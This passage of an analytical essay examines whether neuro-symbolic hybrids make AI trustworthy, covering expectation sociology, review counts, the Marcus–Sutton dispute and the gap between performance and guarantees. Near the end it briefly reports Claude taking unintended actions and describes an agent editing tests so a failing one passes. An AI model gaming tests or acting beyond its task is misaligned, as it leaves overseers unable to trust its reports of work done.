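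It is also a retreat from the original goal, which was to put powerful AI itself behind gatekeepers. One commenter on Ammann's post wrote that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", and later conceded that it could be part of one. Others replied that a careful laboratory achieves little if a hostile state can steal its models. They have a point, and verified software could make such theft harder, but it can't prevent a model from misleading an authorized user.

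ARIA still lists grid balancing as one of the fields where it might demonstrate its tools. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann has left open whether there will be another round of funding for applications before then.

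## Why the promise returns, and the dispute over who was right

Most attempts to make AI reliable with symbolic methods have fallen well short of their supporters' predictions. The promise has survived anyway, and one explanation for its survival applies whether or not the promise is true.

### Promises that raise money

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, introduced a body of research on how claims about a technology's future affect its development. The central idea is older. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that promises turn into requirements, and Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe this as a cycle. It goes roughly as follows:

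1. Researchers make a general promise, such as "hybrid AI will be trustworthy", and it attracts funders and allies.
2. The funders turn it into specific requirements.
3. The researchers get money and a "protected space", where people tolerate early failures.
4. When results arrive, the researchers strengthen the promise, qualify it or replace it, and the cycle starts again.

A promise may help make itself true by attracting the people and money needed to fulfil it. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) say that promises matter most before a product exists, when nobody can yet show that it is useful.

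DARPA's 2022 call for neuro-symbolic systems fits the first three steps well, since it turned a general promise of trustworthy AI into requirements and let the teams start in simulation. But one team's published results measured how well its drone searched for targets, so part of the promise of trustworthiness was eventually measured as performance.

Amazon's checks on chatbot answers are an example of the fourth step. The company promised proof in 2024 and advertised an accuracy figure a year later.

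The promise has also reached new audiences. In the 1990s researchers mostly offered explanations to engineers and doctors. *Neurosymbolic AI: The 3rd Wave* (Garcez and Lamb, 2020) related 20 years of research to growing concerns about trust, safety and accountability. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of work up to June 2025, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano write that symbolic techniques promise "governance-ready" explanations. This is more a change of emphasis than a new idea, since Corbett-Clark wrote about a legal right to an explanation in 1998.

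Other parts of the theory fit less well. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, says that when a technology fails, its promoters blame a lack of money, too much regulation or an unprepared society. Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, does quote the journalist Karen Hao's complaint that AI funding has gone almost entirely to neural networks. Hao may well be right, but expert systems had plenty of money in the 1980s and still disappointed their buyers. ARIA doesn't fit Pesch's pattern at all. It had the money, changed course because AI advanced faster than it expected, and said so publicly.

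Marra and colleagues advise academics not to compete with companies for the next "killer app", because companies have far more data and computing power. They see better opportunities in efficiency, constraints, certification and explanations. The advice is sensible, but a sociologist might also see it as a search for a protected space for their own work, where neural networks are weak.

### Weaknesses that really are complementary

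The plainer explanation is that people keep proposing hybrids because networks and rules are good at different things. Belle and Marcus illustrate the limits of pure logic with a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, about 10⁷⁷, so nobody can list the ones that show a cat. A network can learn to recognise cats from examples, but this learning doesn't guarantee that it will obey a rule about them.

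Gallant built his hybrid in 1987, before neuro-symbolic AI was a recognised field that could attract funding. He and so many others probably thought of combining neural networks with symbolic methods because the two have complementary strengths.

Experiments also provide evidence that the strengths can combine. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes work by Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, in which a network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about how they are arranged. Mao says a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92 percent with 7,000. KBANN had a similar advantage when data were scarce.

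But a hybrid can inherit weaknesses as well as strengths. A hybrid driving system with readable rules can still mistake pedestrians for red lights. Complementary strengths are a good reason to try a hybrid, but they don't show that it will be trustworthy, which has to be tested.

### How many papers test it

Research on hybrids has grown quickly. For *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Sarker, Zhou and colleagues searched leading conferences from 2011 onwards and found one paper before 2016 and 40 since 2017. They acknowledge they may have missed papers that used other names for the idea.

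Colelough and Regli (2025) reviewed 158 papers and classed 44 of them, or 28 percent, as concerned with explainability and trustworthiness. They grouped papers by topic, so the count doesn't show how many measured trustworthiness. They also list trustworthiness among the field's significant gaps.

*Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, by Michel-Delétie and Sarker, comes closest to a count of measurements. They searched more than 10,000 papers in the 2021 and 2022 proceedings of major AI conferences and selected 54 in which trustworthiness was a central aim. Of these, 52 were about interpretability (how well people can understand a system), one was about fairness, and one was about safety.

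Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite only five papers for user studies, about 9 percent of the 54 papers. They report that researchers usually judge the interpretability of their own systems and don't often check whether an explanation matches how the system reached its decision. *Neuro-Symbolic AI: Explainability, Challenges, and Future Trends* (2024) rated most of the research it reviewed as low or medium-low in explainability, even though the field often advertises explainability.

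The 9 percent figure has limits. Other papers may have tested their explanations without asking users, and the review left out papers mainly about robustness, which would exclude much of the work on proofs about networks. It also left out, without counting them, "many papers" that treated interpretability as a welcome by-product. On this evidence, few papers measure trustworthiness and many mention it, but nobody seems to have calculated the ratio.

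User studies can also measure the wrong thing. Michel--Delétie and Sarker cite research in which people working with an AI decided faster but less accurately when it gave explanations. They also warn that useless explanations can make the public more willing to accept a system. People could therefore trust a hybrid more even if it is no more trustworthy.

I think the complementary strengths of neural and symbolic methods explain why people keep building hybrids, but the sociology of promises better explains why "trustworthy" appears in so many papers that don't test for trustworthiness.

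### Marcus and Claude Code

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued explicitly in 2018, and again in his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall", that symbolic methods should supplement deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. His opponents often remember him as having rejected deep learning altogether, which Marcus rightly disputes.

Claude Code is an Anthropic program that lets a language model write software. The model outputs a request to read a file, change it or run a test, and ordinary code carries out the request and returns the result. In April 2026, after the program's source code leaked, Marcus pointed in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to a 3,167-line section with 486 branch points, much of it a large if-then conditional. He wrote that John McCarthy would have recognised this as classical AI, and called it a "massive vindication". On X, he counted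 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

These numbers show that Claude Code contains a great deal of conventional software, but not how much that software contributes. Marcus wrote that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, which means training larger networks with more data and computing. Testing this claim would require running the same model with and without the symbolic code, and the same code with a weaker model, but Marcus reports no such comparison.

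The VeriContest programming results suggest that both the model and the system checking its work matter. Claude Opus 4.7 did better inside a system that checked and repaired its work, but GPT-5.5 also beat it without any such system. This is only a rough comparison.

The division is also less clear than it looks, because symbolic tools can help train the network. Marra and colleagues note that solvers and proof checkers already supply training signals for leading models. Some of what a model later does without these tools may therefore depend on symbolic checks used in its training.

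Belle and Marcus make the more careful case that hybrids are the most promising route to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning. They think hybrids are probably necessary because reliable answers require a model of the world, which symbolic methods can provide. But their argument doesn't rule out a network that learns such a model on its own.

They also cite 2025 studies by Apple and Salesforce in which language models struggled with exact procedures. Those results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026, which have written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But that proof supports their broader argument, because the models used Lean to check every step.

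### Sutton and LeCun

Opponents of hybrids quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and error, more than any other critic. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation work better. Researchers tend to build in human knowledge, he wrote, because it helps within the length of a typical project, but over a slightly longer period computation gets much cheaper and the general methods overtake it.

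In late 2025 he told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that the lesson still applied and that adding a "symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The Tech (2026) reports that he also considers today's language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, because he wants agents that keep learning from experience while in use. According to The Decoder, he sees the models' knowledge as built in at design time.

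In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) separates two readings of the essay. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs, and the soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have usually lost to those relying on computation. The history of chess, Go and speech recognition supports the soft reading but doesn't establish the hard one. Stockfish, the best chess program, still combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves.

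Sutton's lesson is a strong argument against Cyc, whose staff spent decades writing down common sense, but a weak one against Lean or a logic solver. These tools contain general rules of reasoning rather than a specialist's opinions, and faster computers let them search more possibilities. AlphaProof combined learning and search on a large scale, so both Sutton and Marcus could reasonably cite it as support for their views.

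Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. The usual technical reason is that backpropagation has to calculate how a small change in a weight changes the final error. A logical rule often gives the same answer after a small change and then suddenly switches from "go" to "stop", which leaves backpropagation no basis for adjusting the weight.

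There are several ways round this, and Marra and colleagues describe one called abductive learning. Suppose a network reads two handwritten digits as 4 and 6, but their labelled sum is 9. A logic program searches for a small correction that fits the sum, such as 4 and 5, and the network then trains on those digits as ordinary labels. Backpropagation never has to pass through the logic, so the two kinds of system are clearly compatible in principle. But the method can still teach the network wrong meanings, because the digits might really be 3 and 6.

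### Whether a Python interpreter counts

Marcus had made a similar claim in 2025, when language models did better on some tests if they could write and run Python programs. In a Hacker News discussion of his essay *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter wrote that if this counts as a win for Marcus, the major AI companies have been "winning" since 2022. Another defended him, saying the essay's point was that leading figures in the field had consistently dismissed the need for symbolic tools. Marcus gives much the same answer, and predicts that people will soon forget they ever disagreed.

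The critic is right that a very broad definition of "neurosymbolic" does little to settle the dispute. A commenter on Marcus's Claude Code post noted that OpenAI already used simple string matching to flag forbidden content in the GPT-3 era. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, nearly every commercial chatbot qualifies, including the unreliable ones.

Some definitions are stricter. In *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?* (2022), Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues require the neural and symbolic parts to inform each other. Michel--Délétie and Sarker excluded systems that merely produced a symbolic output, such as a graph that nothing else used. Belle and Marcus mention in a footnote that people disagree about whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, and leave the question open.

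What a tool can reject matters more for safety. Suppose a customer paid $2,350 after a 17 percent discount and asks for the original price. A model might write 2,350 × 1.17, which gives $2,749.50, but the right calculation is 2,350 ÷ 0.83, or about $2,831. Python will run either one because it doesn't check whether the calculation answers the customer's question. Lean, which is also symbolic, rejects a proof with a wrong step even if the syntax is correct.

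### Better performance and guaranteed behaviour

The dispute over credit confuses two claims. One is that symbolic tools help AI complete more tasks on average. The other is that they guarantee how it behaves, which has to be true in every case the guarantee covers. An agent could go from completing 70 percent of its tasks to 95 percent and still do something disastrous in one of the tasks it fails.

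| Evidence | Better performance? | Guaranteed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Mao's object-recognition system | Yes, it needs far less data | No |
| Claude Code | The whole system performs well, but nobody has isolated the symbolic part's share | No |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes, every accepted proof establishes the statement as written |
| Shields in simulated tasks | Usually | Yes, if the environment fits the model |
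| A program that blocks forbidden refunds | It may lower performance by blocking permitted ones | Yes, for that rule, if the shop's records are right and no refund bypasses it |

The survey that Marcus's supporters like to cite concerns the first claim. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and the vast majority said no. Their answers are expert opinion about what AI will be able to do, and don't address whether anyone can prove that the result is safe. Sutton's lesson is also about performance. A monitor that makes an aircraft slightly slower may be well worth having, even if a larger network would fly better without it.

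Tools can also make an agent less safe, because a model with access to a computer can delete files as well as give bad advice. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, so conventional software around a model doesn't guarantee its behaviour. Marcus doesn't claim otherwise. He calls the symbolic part of Claude Code a mess, and says trustworthy AI will need much more knowledge, reasoning and modelling of the world. Belle and Marcus write that hybrids are not "a magic solution for trustworthiness", partly because formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

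The two claims are easy to confuse because in mathematics one tool supports both. When Lean rejects a proof, the error message helps the model improve it, and the rejection prevents a false proof from being accepted. Software tests also help a programming agent improve its code, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong. An agent that is allowed to edit the tests can also make a failing one pass without fixing the program.
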